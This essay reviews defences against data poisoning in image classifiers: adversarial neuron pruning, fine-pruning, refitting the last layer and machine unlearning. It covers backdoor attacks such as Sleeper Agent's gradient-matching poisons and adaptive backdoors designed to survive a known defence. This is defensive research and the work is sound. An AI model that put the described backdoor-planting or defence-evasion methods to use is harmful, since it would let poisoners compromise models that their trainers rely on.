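Wu and Wang ran this maximisation on three ResNet-18s, taking 300 small gradient steps each time. One network was clean, one had the BadNets backdoor, and one had an "input-aware" backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. Most of their errors were images misclassified as the target class, although none of the images carried a trigger, while the clean network misclassified images as other classes. BadNets relabelling gives the target class extra training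 images, and this imbalance might have caused the difference by itself, so Wu and Wang also trained a clean network with the same imbalance. It was hardly more sensitive than the ordinary clean network.

The paper's explanation is that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, but the perturbation can activate them. If a neuron's $a$ and $b$ are both positive but tiny on a clean image, the perturbation can enlarge both. If one is negative, the perturbation can shrink that one and enlarge the other. At a budget of 0.4, this can activate a dormant neuron as long as the negative term is less than $1.4/0.6\approx 2.3$ times the size of the positive one. The active neuron then pushes the later layers towards the target class, as it would if the trigger were present.

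The argument doesn't cover every dormant neuron. Wu and Wang add in a footnote that shrinking a negative weight term or bias still raises the output. But the usual nonlinear function outputs zero for any negative sum, so a neuron with both terms negative stays dormant however the perturbation rescales them, unless changes in earlier layers alter its input. The experiment does show that enough backdoor neurons are close to activation for the effect to appear. A backdoored network can already send almost any image to one wrong class, so triggering that behaviour is an easy way to raise the loss.

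### From sensitive neurons to a pruned network

The trainer now has to decide which neurons to delete. A mask $m_k$ of 1 keeps neuron $k$, and a mask of 0 sets its weights to zero. Trying every combination for 4,810 neurons is impossible, so ANP lets each mask take any value between 0 and 1 during the optimisation and minimises

$$\alpha\,L(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{1})+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon}L(\mathbf{m}+\boldsymbol\delta,\ \mathbf{1}+\boldsymbol\xi).$$

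The first term is the masked network's ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is its loss under the worst perturbation. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances them, and the standard setting of 0.2 puts most of the weight on the second. Biases have no masks because removing them would further reduce clean accuracy.

Together, the two terms lower a backdoor neuron's mask more than a useful neuron's. A neuron that is dormant on clean images contributes almost nothing to the first term, whatever its mask. In the second term, the perturbation activates it, which raises the loss, so the gradient pushes its mask down. For a neuron that helps to recognise trucks, lowering the mask also raises the first term, which pushes the mask back up. Unlike in fine-tuning, dormant neurons receive a gradient, because the perturbation activates them.

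The procedure runs as follows.

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images, with random crops and flips, and draw a random starting perturbation for every neuron within the budget.
3. Compute how the loss depends on each perturbation, move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, move the masks a little in the direction that lowers the combined objective, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
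5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 batches, which is about 500 passes through a clean set of 500 images.
6. Delete every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and return all the others to full strength.

Step 3 crudely approximates the maximisation by taking one large step instead of 300 small ones. This shortens the run time, which Wu and Wang report as about 242 seconds for ANP, compared with 94 for fine-tuning. Step 6 uses the mask only to decide whether to keep or delete each neuron, so a neuron that ends with a mask of 0.3 goes back to its original weights.

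ResNet-18 needs a variant of ANP because it uses batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's weighted sum to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the perturbation multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, the normalisation cancels the change. ANP therefore perturbs the two learned parameters instead, so the neuron's output becomes $\sigma\left((1+\delta)\gamma\hat z+(1+\xi)\beta\right)$, where $\hat z$ is the normalised sum. It applies the mask to these parameters in a similar way.

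### What the repair takes for granted

ANP deletes neurons and never retrains the ones that remain. Wu and Wang count this as a strength, with some justification. Fine-tuning on 500 images with a learning rate high enough to remove most backdoors lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points on average, which they attribute to the network losing old features and learning poor new ones from so little data. But deleting neurons can't add a feature the network lacks, so the network must already classify clean images well before pruning.

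The harmful neurons must also be separable from the useful ones. ANP keeps or prunes each filter as a whole, so if a filter responds to both the trigger and birds' wings, the trainer must either keep part of the backdoor or lose some of the model's ability to recognise birds.

Finally, the clean set must contain no poisoned images, since both terms of the objective use it. If its images carried the poisoner's pattern, the neurons that respond to the pattern would lower the measured loss, so the first term would protect them from pruning.

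### Six backdoors on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Wu and Wang repaired ResNet-18s with six different backdoors. They used 500 clean images and the same settings throughout, with a budget of 0.4, $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Checkerboard in one corner | 93.73% → 90.20% | 99.97% → 0.45% |
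| Blend | Faint random noise over the whole image | 94.82% → 93.44% | 100.0% → 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target | Different for each image | 93.89% → 92.62% | 98.49% → 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all targets | Different for each image; each class goes to the next | 94.10% → 92.79% | 92.88% → 0.86% |
| Clean-label | Checkerboards in all four corners, labels correct | 93.78% → 92.67% | 99.94% → 3.98% |
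| Sinusoidal | Faint stripes, labels correct | 93.64% → 93.40% | 94.26% → 0.28% |

ANP lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points on average. Fine-pruning lowered it by 2.00 points and left an average attack success rate of about 21%, mostly because of the Blend and input-aware backdoors. On BadNets, the simplest of the six backdoors, ANP lost more accuracy than fine-pruning (3.53 points against 1.55), but fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 5.34%. With only 50 clean images, ANP still kept the attack success rate below 6% for all six backdoors, though clean accuracy fell further.

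### Which parts of the method matter

To see whether the perturbations are necessary, Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves only the ordinary loss. The attack success rate on BadNets then stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask came close to zero. Deleting the neurons with the smallest masks removed the backdoor after about 5% of the neurons were gone, but clean accuracy started to fall badly at the same point. With perturbations, clean accuracy stayed fairly high. So the ordinary loss gives backdoor neurons slightly smaller masks, but the perturbations are needed to separate them from useful neurons.

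A more thorough search for the worst perturbation would presumably separate them even better. Wu and Wang tested this on the Blend backdoor by taking more gradient steps in the inner maximisation, with two budgets.

| Steps | Neurons pruned, budget 0.1 | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Neurons pruned, budget 0.4 | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
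| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

More steps help when the perturbation budget is small but do harm at the standard budget, even though ANP then removes more neurons. Wu and Wang explain that a strong perturbation makes many neurons sensitive, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. ANP therefore works when the perturbation is strong enough to activate the backdoor neurons but too weak to make most of the others disrupt the network's predictions, and solving its objective more fully does not always improve the defence.

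A trainer who has no trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains, but choosing settings by clean accuracy would be a mistake. At both budgets in the table, the setting with the highest clean accuracy leaves the most of the backdoor. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a backdoor the trainer has planted herself, such as BadNets, and using the same settings on the suspect network. They found that an $\alpha$ of 0.2 chosen on BadNets also suits Blend. This approach is reasonable if the unknown backdoor behaves like the planted one, but a careful poisoner would try to prevent that.

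Within one kind of attack, the method works across a fairly wide range of settings. On BadNets, any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 kept clean accuracy at 90% or more and the attack success rate below 4%. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones. However, MobileNet-V2 needed a budget of 0.2 because the optimisation failed to converge at 0.4. The share of neurons to delete varied more. ResNet-18 kept its backdoor until about 5% of its neurons were deleted, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy when more than 5% were deleted.

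ANP can identify some of the backdoor neurons within 20 mask updates. Deleting the 4% of neurons with the smallest masks at that point left an attack success rate of 6.28% and clean accuracy of 86.65%. After 2,000 updates, the trainer has to delete about one percentage point more of the neurons than after a shorter run to get the same effect. Wu and Wang conjecture that the longer optimisation also gives small masks to sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor. Clean networks have such neurons too, so a small mask is evidence that a neuron is sensitive and only indirect evidence of a backdoor.

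The choice of layer to prune also matters. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, deleting two neurons from the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and kept accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons from a later, fully connected layer left the attack success rate at 4.42% and lowered accuracy to 92.48%.

### Sleeper Agent

The clearest failure involves poisons that look much like availability perturbations. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduces a backdoor whose trigger, a small coloured patch, never appears in the training data. The poisoner picks 500 images of the target class, 1% of CIFAR-10, and keeps their correct labels but changes their pixel values by at most 16 levels, twice the usual budget for unlearnable examples.

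The poisoner chooses these changes by matching gradients. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on images of one chosen class, with the patch added and the target class as their label. A trainer who lowered this loss would be installing the backdoor herself. She never sees such images, but the poisoner can make the perturbed images move the weights in nearly the same direction by minimising

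$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the perturbed images with their true labels. The expression is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The poisoner computes both on a source network and retrains it several times along the way, so that it reflects the effect of the poisons. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the resulting data keeps about 92% clean accuracy and assigns 85.27% of patched images to the target class.

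Souri and colleagues then applied ANP with four thresholds.

| ANP threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.31% | 85.27% |
| 0.05 | 80.05% | 51.03% |
| 0.10 | 71.75% | 27.87% |
| 0.15 | 50.47% | 17.77% |
| 0.20 | 16.56% | 3.35% |

None of these is a usable repair. The low attack success rate in the last row means little, because the network's accuracy there is only 16.56%. Training from scratch on adversarially perturbed images gave 88.63% clean accuracy and 52.83% attack success, a better trade-off than the mildest threshold.

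Correct labels can't be the whole reason, since ANP removed both correctly labelled backdoors in the main experiment. Those attacks show the network the trigger itself, which it can learn as a separate pattern. Sleeper Agent's poisons have to work through the target class's own images, so the backdoor may end up in the same neurons as ordinary features. That would violate the assumption that backdoor neurons can be separated from the rest, but this is a guess, because the experiment didn't identify which neurons were responsible.

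The settings may also explain some of the poor result. ANP lowered accuracy by 12 points at a threshold of 0.05, but by only 1.47 points on average at 0.20 in Wu and Wang's experiments. Entangled features could produce such a difference, but so could a badly chosen budget or a very small clean set, and Souri and colleagues don't state how many clean images they used. They were also testing another group's defence against their own attack. Still, their result is the closest the backdoor literature has to a test of ANP on faint, optimised, correctly labelled perturbations, and ANP did badly even though the network started with high clean accuracy.

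### Hidden and adaptive backdoors

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested ANP more broadly and tuned its settings for each attack. Across 12 backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, ANP lowered the average attack success rate from 96.34% to 14.25% and clean accuracy from 93.54% to 90.64%. It nearly eliminated five of the backdoors. It did worst against a feature-collision attack, which makes the network's internal features for poisoned and clean images coincide. ANP deleted 199 neurons, more than for any other attack, but the attack success rate was still 74.75% and clean accuracy fell to 81.97%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that ANP can't locate backdoor neurons when the attack has merged them with clean ones.

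In their test of the Blend attack, ANP needed to delete only 42 neurons, compared with 233 in the original paper, and both repairs left about 0.5% of the attack. The two groups trained separate networks, so the backdoors may differ in size. It is also possible that most of the 233 were harmless neurons that the network could spare, rather than backdoor neurons.

In an adaptive attack, the poisoner knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Li, Lyu and colleagues built two. In one, they trained the backdoored network to imitate the internal activations of a clean network. In the other, they perturbed the neurons that their own defence had identified as part of the backdoor, then fine-tuned the network on clean images. After adversarial neuron pruning, the first attack still had a success rate of 24.81%. Pruning reduced the second attack's success rate from 73.36% to 54.01%,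 and clean accuracy from 88.56% to 83.06%.

Their own method, reconstructive neuron pruning, did better, leaving 13.22% and 18.09%. It first makes the network forget the clean images, then restores accuracy by adjusting one mask per filter, and deletes the filters whose masks shrink. The researchers were comparing ANP with their own defence, but they aimed both attacks at their defence rather than at ANP. An attack aimed at ANP could probably weaken it more.

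### ANP's present standing

In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 12 attacks and 16 defences, ANP was among the methods that worked well on three datasets of small images. It did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It remained effective against all but a few attacks at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and tended to delete more neurons at higher rates. For the sinusoidal stripes, for example, it deleted 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%.

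Li, Lyu and colleagues saw a similar decline on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. ANP had defended against the striped trigger on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy, but on the larger ImageNet photographs the attack still succeeded 25.53% of the time after pruning, and clean accuracy fell from 88.18% to 52.52%.

It is not yet clear how ANP ranks against the defences of 2025 and 2026. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, but ANP was not one of the 16 defences they tested. Fine-pruning was still the third most popular baseline in the papers they reviewed. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

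Abad and colleagues' experiments suggest that a defence's success on small images is a poor guide to how it will do on larger ones. On the full ImageNet, only one defence removed the backdoors and kept accuracy high, and it screens the data before training. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher. It did about as well as ANP on CIFAR-10 in Li, Lyu and colleagues' comparison, but Abad and colleagues found that it severely damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet.

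## What pruning and fine-tuning can do for an availability-poisoned model

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) starts from a network that classifies more than 90% of clean images correctly, but a ResNet-18 trained on unlearnable examples usually classifies only 10% to 20% correctly. A limited search found no published test of ANP, fine-pruning or neural attention distillation on such a network. The best available answer therefore comes from reasoning about how the methods work and from experiments that each cover part of the question.

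### A classifier with two inputs

Whether deleting a shortcut restores accuracy depends on what else the network has learned. A very small example shows why.

Suppose each image belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability, and a classifier receives two numbers about it. The core feature, $c=y+n$, stands for the image's real content, where $n$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The shortcut, $s$, stands for the network's response to the poisoner's cue. The classifier computes

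$$z=w_c\,c+w_s\,s$$

and predicts the sign of $z$.

In a backdoored classifier, both weights are 1. Clean inputs carry no trigger, so $s=0$ and the prediction depends only on $c$. It is correct with probability $\Phi(1)\approx 84\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The poisoner's trigger sets $s=-3y$, which shifts the average of $yz$ from 1 to $-2$, so the prediction is wrong with probability $\Phi(2)\approx 98\%$. Deleting $s$ leaves clean accuracy at 84% and cuts the error rate on triggered inputs to 16%, the same as on clean inputs.

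In an availability-poisoned classifier, the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, so it gets a weight of 1 and the core feature gets only 0.1. Clean test images don't contain the poisoner's noise, but the neurons that learned to detect it still respond to something in the photograph. Their response is now unrelated to the label, so let $s$ be another standard normal number. Then $z=0.1c+s$, and $yz$ has mean 0.1 and variance $0.1^2+1^2=1.01$, so accuracy is $\Phi(0.1/\sqrt{1.01})\approx 54\%$. Deleting $s$ leaves $z=0.1c$, which has the same sign as $c$, so accuracy rises to 84%.

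That recovery depends entirely on the small weight on the core feature. If training had given the core feature no weight, deleting $s$ would leave the model nothing to predict from. If training had tied that feature to the wrong class, as targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) may do, deleting $s$ would make predictions worse.

| Classifier | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Clean accuracy | After deleting $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
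| Backdoored | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Poisoned, content drowned out | 0.1 | 1 | 54% | 84% |
| Poisoned, content ignored | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Poisoned, content tied to the wrong class | −0.1 | 1 | 46% | 16% |

Pruning therefore raises accuracy only if the network learned real features and connected them to the right classes, but the shortcut outweighs them in its predictions.

The example also depends on the shortcut being active on clean images. If $s$ were zero on them, the classifier with weights of 0.1 and 1 would already be 84% accurate, and the attack would have failed. Similarly, in a real network, deleting a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image changes no clean prediction. Any neuron whose deletion raises clean accuracy must therefore be active on some clean images, whereas backdoor pruning methods look for neurons that are dormant on clean images.

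### ANP on a network that already fails

What follows from this for ANP and fine-pruning is a deduction from the way they work, not an experimental result.

Fine-pruning deletes the least active neurons first, so it would begin with neurons that can't be responsible for the failure and might reach the harmful ones only after removing most of the layer. Most of any recovery would have to come from its second step, fine-tuning on clean images.

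ANP doesn't rank neurons by activity, so its behaviour is harder to predict. The first of the two terms in its objective is the ordinary loss on clean images, which is already high on an availability-poisoned network because of some of the active neurons. Lowering those neurons' masks would reduce the loss without any perturbation. This term might therefore be the more helpful of the two here, although it could not by itself separate the BadNets neurons from useful ones.

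However, a falling loss doesn't always mean better predictions. We can see this in the two-input example using the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. When the core weight is 0.1, deleting the shortcut lowers the average loss from 0.76 to 0.65 and raises accuracy by 30 points. When the core weight is zero, deletion lowers the loss by a similar amount, from 0.81 to 0.69, but only because the classifier's guesses are no longer confident, and accuracy doesn't change.

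With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ and an accuracy of 10%. A network that is confidently wrong has a higher loss. ANP could therefore substantially improve its objective by shrinking the masks of much of the network, and it would then delete those neurons.

The perturbation term is probably less informative for an availability-poisoned network than for a backdoored one, where perturbing neurons can activate the backdoor and send inputs to one wrong class. An availability-poisoned network misclassifies most clean images even without perturbation, and it may not have one small group of neurons that is especially sensitive to it. In Wu and Wang's own tests, ANP left more of the backdoor in place when a strong perturbation made many neurons sensitive at once.

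The number of neurons that respond to the noise also matters, because ANP relies on the neurons it keeps to classify images. In a network trained entirely on perturbed images, the response to the noise produced nearly all of the correct answers during training, so the network may classify images mainly through those neurons. Pruning them without retraining would then leave very little ability to classify images.

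Unlike someone repairing a backdoor, the trainer can tell directly from clean accuracy whether the repair has worked. At 20% accuracy, a test on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a recovery of 30 points would be unmistakable. The trainer could try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest clean accuracy. She should measure that accuracy on clean images she has held back, because the masks will partly fit the images used to optimise them.

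### Refitting the last layer

The most useful evidence on whether pruning has anything to recover comes from an experiment that involved no pruning. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) measured how much useful image content a network's features contain after training on poisoned data.

In a ResNet-18, the final linear layer turns 512 features into ten class scores. The researchers trained the network on each of 11 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs and saved a copy after every epoch. In each copy, they discarded the final layer and kept the others fixed. They then computed the features of 5,000 random clean training images, rescaled each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and fitted a new final layer by logistic regression. If the new layer classifies clean test images well, the features must carry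 information about what the images show.

The technique is called deep feature reweighting, and other researchers had developed it for networks that rely on misleading cues in ordinary, unpoisoned data.

The main control is a ResNet-18 with random weights. Refitting its last layer on the same number of clean images gives 35.97% accuracy, compared with 10% from guessing, because even random filters preserve some information about colours and shapes. A refit that raises a poisoned network's accuracy from 14% to 34% is therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything useful.

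For each poison, the table compares accuracy after ordinary training with the highest accuracy from a refit at any of the 60 epochs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report the ordinary-training accuracy in a separate experiment.

| Poison | Accuracy without repair | Best refit | Difference from random network, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 7.96% | 69.99% | +34.02 |
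| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 40.78% | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Four coloured squares per class | 10.32% | 48.09% | +12.12 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Separable patch noise | 25.75% | 43.31% | +7.34 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86% | 41.02% | +5.05 |
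| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.56% | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 38.98% | +3.01 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

(The neural tangent attack optimises its noise on a mathematical approximation of how wide networks train. The robust version of error-minimising noise is meant to survive adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the images herself.)

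Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that networks can learn generalisable features from unlearnable datasets, and for six of the 11 poisons the gain over random features is at least 10 points. But the gain is at most 5 points for all four poisons that use error-minimising noise, and class-wise error-minimising noise left features slightly worse than random ones. These margins are uncertain because they assume the random network scores 35.97%, while a figure caption in the paper gives its score as 40%. If 40% is correct, sample-wise error-minimising noise shows no gain.

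The researchers also point out that every refitted network had a lower test loss than the random one, and they take this as further evidence of useful features. This evidence is weak because the random network's refitted layer was evidently overconfident. Its loss of 2.379 was worse than the 2.303 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. The network poisoned with class-wise error-minimising noise had a lower loss than the random network, at 2.037, but classified fewer images correctly.

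None of these refits comes close to the 82.6% accuracy that Yu, Zhang and colleagues got by training only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10. The poisoned images also contain much more useful information than the refits recover. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the images with sample-wise error-minimising noise, it reached 85.64%, compared with 39.56% for the best refit after ordinary training.

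### Early and finished networks

The refit figures come from the best of 60 saved networks, which was often an early one. Someone who trains the network herself can save copies during training and use her clean images to choose among them.

For TAP, a defender can refit the last layer of the finished network and get nearly 70% accuracy on clean images, even though the original last layer classifies only about 8% of them correctly. The features improved throughout training while accuracy fell below chance. In the same group's earlier study of learning speed, a network trained on a similar poison seemed to lose what it had learned. The refits suggest that it kept learning useful features and that the problem was largely in how its last layer used them.

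Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that TAP's noise contains features that trained networks use, so learning to detect them also helps a network with clean images. In the two-input example, such a network corresponds to the classifier with a core weight of −0.1. Deleting the shortcut lowers its accuracy to 16%, but refitting can change the sign of the core weight and raise accuracy to 84%. So the poison whose model is most accurate after refitting may be a poor candidate for pruning.

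Under the neural tangent attack, as under TAP, the features improve throughout training. With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, the network learns useful features in the first epochs, but continued training on the synthetic patterns corrupts them. For random noise, the best refit of the last layer is hardly better than stopping early with the original one, which gave 66.58% in the earlier study.

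A ResNet-18 trained on data with sample-wise error-minimising noise did not have much better features than random weights at any stage of training, possibly because its weights barely moved from their random starting values. Ye and colleagues found that training on unlearnable examples produced smaller weights than training on clean data from the same starting point, and inferred that the poisoned network's updates were slower and smaller.

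Ye and colleagues also report that only a few "key parameters" develop very differently on clean and poisoned data, but their evidence doesn't give the trainer a short list of neurons to prune. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data and LeNet-5, a small image network, on handwritten digits, each with and without the one-pixel shortcut. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights had moved most during training, and the clearest differences appeared along the first two. Each direction combines many weights, possibly from every neuron in the network, and principal component analysis always concentrates movement into a few directions.

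### Other networks and larger images

The architecture, as well as the poison, affects how much useful content survives. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the refits with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two older convolutional networks, and with a vision transformer, which divides the image into small patches and relates them to one another.

| Poison | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
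| None (random weights) | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |
| Autoregressive noise | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |

The transformer did at least 7.5 points better than its random control on all 11 poisons. GoogLeNet did worse than its control on five of them, although that control was unusually strong. A trainer who suspects error-minimising noise might therefore recover more accuracy from a transformer, but 50% on CIFAR-10 is still poor, since the same transformer reaches 84.99% when trained on clean data.

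Refitting also recovers more accuracy from TAP than from other poisons on other datasets, though the amount varies widely. On photographs of house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained on TAP reached 87.06% accuracy after refitting, compared with 96.33% from clean training. The other three poisons tested there left features worse than random. On CIFAR-100, refitting gave 44.37% for TAP and 16.12% for sample-wise error-minimising noise, compared with 74.14% for clean training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 20.22%, 8.44% and 78.92%.

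Some of that decline may come from having fewer clean images per class rather than from the features. The 5,000 clean images amount to 500 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 50 per class on the two 100-class datasets. Refitting a cleanly trained network on the same images would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include this test.

### From refitting to pruning and fine-tuning

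Deleting one of the 512 final features is the same as setting its ten weights in the last layer to zero. Refitting that layer can do this too, and it can also strengthen a feature, weaken it or connect it to a different class. So when refitting can't raise accuracy much above 40%, as with error-minimising noise on a ResNet-18, deleting final features is unlikely to do better.

That isn't a strict limit on ANP, for two reasons. First, the refitted layer has 5,130 parameters and only 5,000 images to learn them from, so it probably overfits, whereas choosing which features to keep allows less overfitting. Second, ANP also deletes filters in earlier layers. If the response to the noise drowns out useful signals midway through the network, a last-layer refit can't detect them, but removing that response there could produce better final features than any refit of the existing ones.

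Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so it is the only one of these repairs that can create features the network never learned. The two-input example suggests that it should work better here than it does on backdoors. With the logistic loss, the gradient for the shortcut's weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_s}\ln\left(1+e^{-yz}\right)=-\frac{y\,s}{1+e^{yz}}.$$

In the backdoored classifier, $s$ is zero on every clean input, so this gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the backdoor unchanged. In the availability-poisoned classifier, $s$ is active but unrelated to the label, so fine-tuning on enough clean data drives its weight towards zero and raises the core weight towards 2, the best value for this problem. This happens whether the core weight starts at 0.1, 0 or −0.1. In a real network, though, the core feature has to be computed by earlier layers, and if they don't compute it,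 fine-tuning has to train them to do so from the clean images.

Fine-tuning also puts less clean accuracy at risk in an availability-poisoned model than in a backdoored one. When Wu and Wang fine-tuned backdoored networks on 500 images, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the average remaining attack success rate from about 12% to 3%, but it also increased the loss of clean accuracy from 3.53 to 7.04 points. A trainer whose network is only 15% accurate can accept large changes to the weights. But the more she changes them, the closer fine-tuning comes to training a new network on the clean set alone. Starting from the poisoned weights is worthwhile only if they are a better starting point than random ones, and the GoogLeNet refits show that they can be worse.

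Neural attention distillation would probably face the same limit, because its fine-tuned teacher can transfer only the useful features that the model learned despite the poisoning and those it learned from the clean images. There may be few of these if the poison is error-minimising noise and the clean set is small.

Li and colleagues describe the damage from unlearnable data as often irrevocable, which fits some poisons better than others. Even at the end of training on TAP-poisoned data, a ResNet-18 contains features good enough for 70% accuracy, but there is little sign that a network trained on data with error-minimising noise contains anything a repair could recover.

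### Repair when the poison is known

Experiments on machine unlearning provide some evidence on full fine-tuning after poisoning. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training samples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods and gave each a complete list of the poisoned samples. One method continues to train the whole network on the remaining clean data, which is ordinary fine-tuning with an unusually large clean set.

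Their "indiscriminate" poison is an availability attack, but it works very differently from unlearnable examples. The poisoner finds a set of weights with low test accuracy, then perturbs a few training images so that the gradient of the training loss vanishes at those weights and training can settle there. On CIFAR-10, the researchers poisoned 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the 50,000 images and trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. They allowed each method up to 10 more epochs, a tenth of the original computation.

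| Repair | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continue training all layers | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, a teacher–student method | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Continue training the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |

Retraining without the poisons gave an accuracy of 89.24%. Continued training of the whole network came within three points of that, even when the poison had lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Gradient ascent, which reverses the updates from the poisoned samples, reduced accuracy to 10%.

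The two methods that changed only the last layers left the network less accurate than no repair at all. This probably isn't evidence against refitting, because the earlier layers stayed fixed and the original last layers had already reached 81.67% on top of them. The frozen features could therefore support at least that accuracy, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried only small learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and the network with newly initialised last layers still gained more than two points between the eighth and tenth epochs. Logistic regression on fixed features, as in the refitting study, is less prone to this problem because its loss has no poor local minima.

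The results for full fine-tuning are encouraging but don't transfer directly to unlearnable examples. In these experiments, the trainer knew which images were poisoned and had about 49,000 clean ones left. If every image had error-minimising noise, removing the poisoned ones would leave no training set. The poisoned network also still classified 70% to 82% of test images correctly, so it had learned plenty of real features.

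### Accuracy restored, influence left

Continued training worked much less well on other poisons in the same experiments. One was a targeted attack, which makes the network misclassify a few chosen test images while leaving its general accuracy intact. Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless poison to measure leftover influence. They added independent random noise to 1.5% of the training images and kept a record of each pattern $\xi$. For each poisoned image, they then computed

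$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the network retains no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero over the poisoned images. This noise has hardly any effect on accuracy.

Continued training kept test accuracy high but typically failed to remove either the targeted attack or the traces of random noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that no method they tested works against every poison. Their claim that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning is too harsh, since in their own data SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.62% to 84.15% in the hardest case.

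Two explanations have been proposed for the failures. The first is that poisoned samples move the weights further than the same number of clean samples would, so a short repair can't undo the change. The second is that poisoned samples move the weights in directions that gradients from clean samples hardly affect. The first was tested with logistic regression on ResNet-18 features and the second with linear regression.

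Linear regression shows why this matters less for an availability attack. The squared-error gradient from a clean image $x$ with target $y$ is proportional to $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, so it points along $x$. If part of the weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to every clean image, training on clean images never changes it. But that part also contributes nothing to $w\cdot x$ on those images, so it can affect predictions only on inputs that contain something unusual, such as a trigger. Damage that lowers clean accuracy must involve directions that clean images do contain, and training on clean images can change the weights in those directions.

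A deep network isn't linear, so this is only a partial explanation, but it fits the results. It also means a trainer who faces only an availability attack can ignore any remaining influence once clean accuracy is back.

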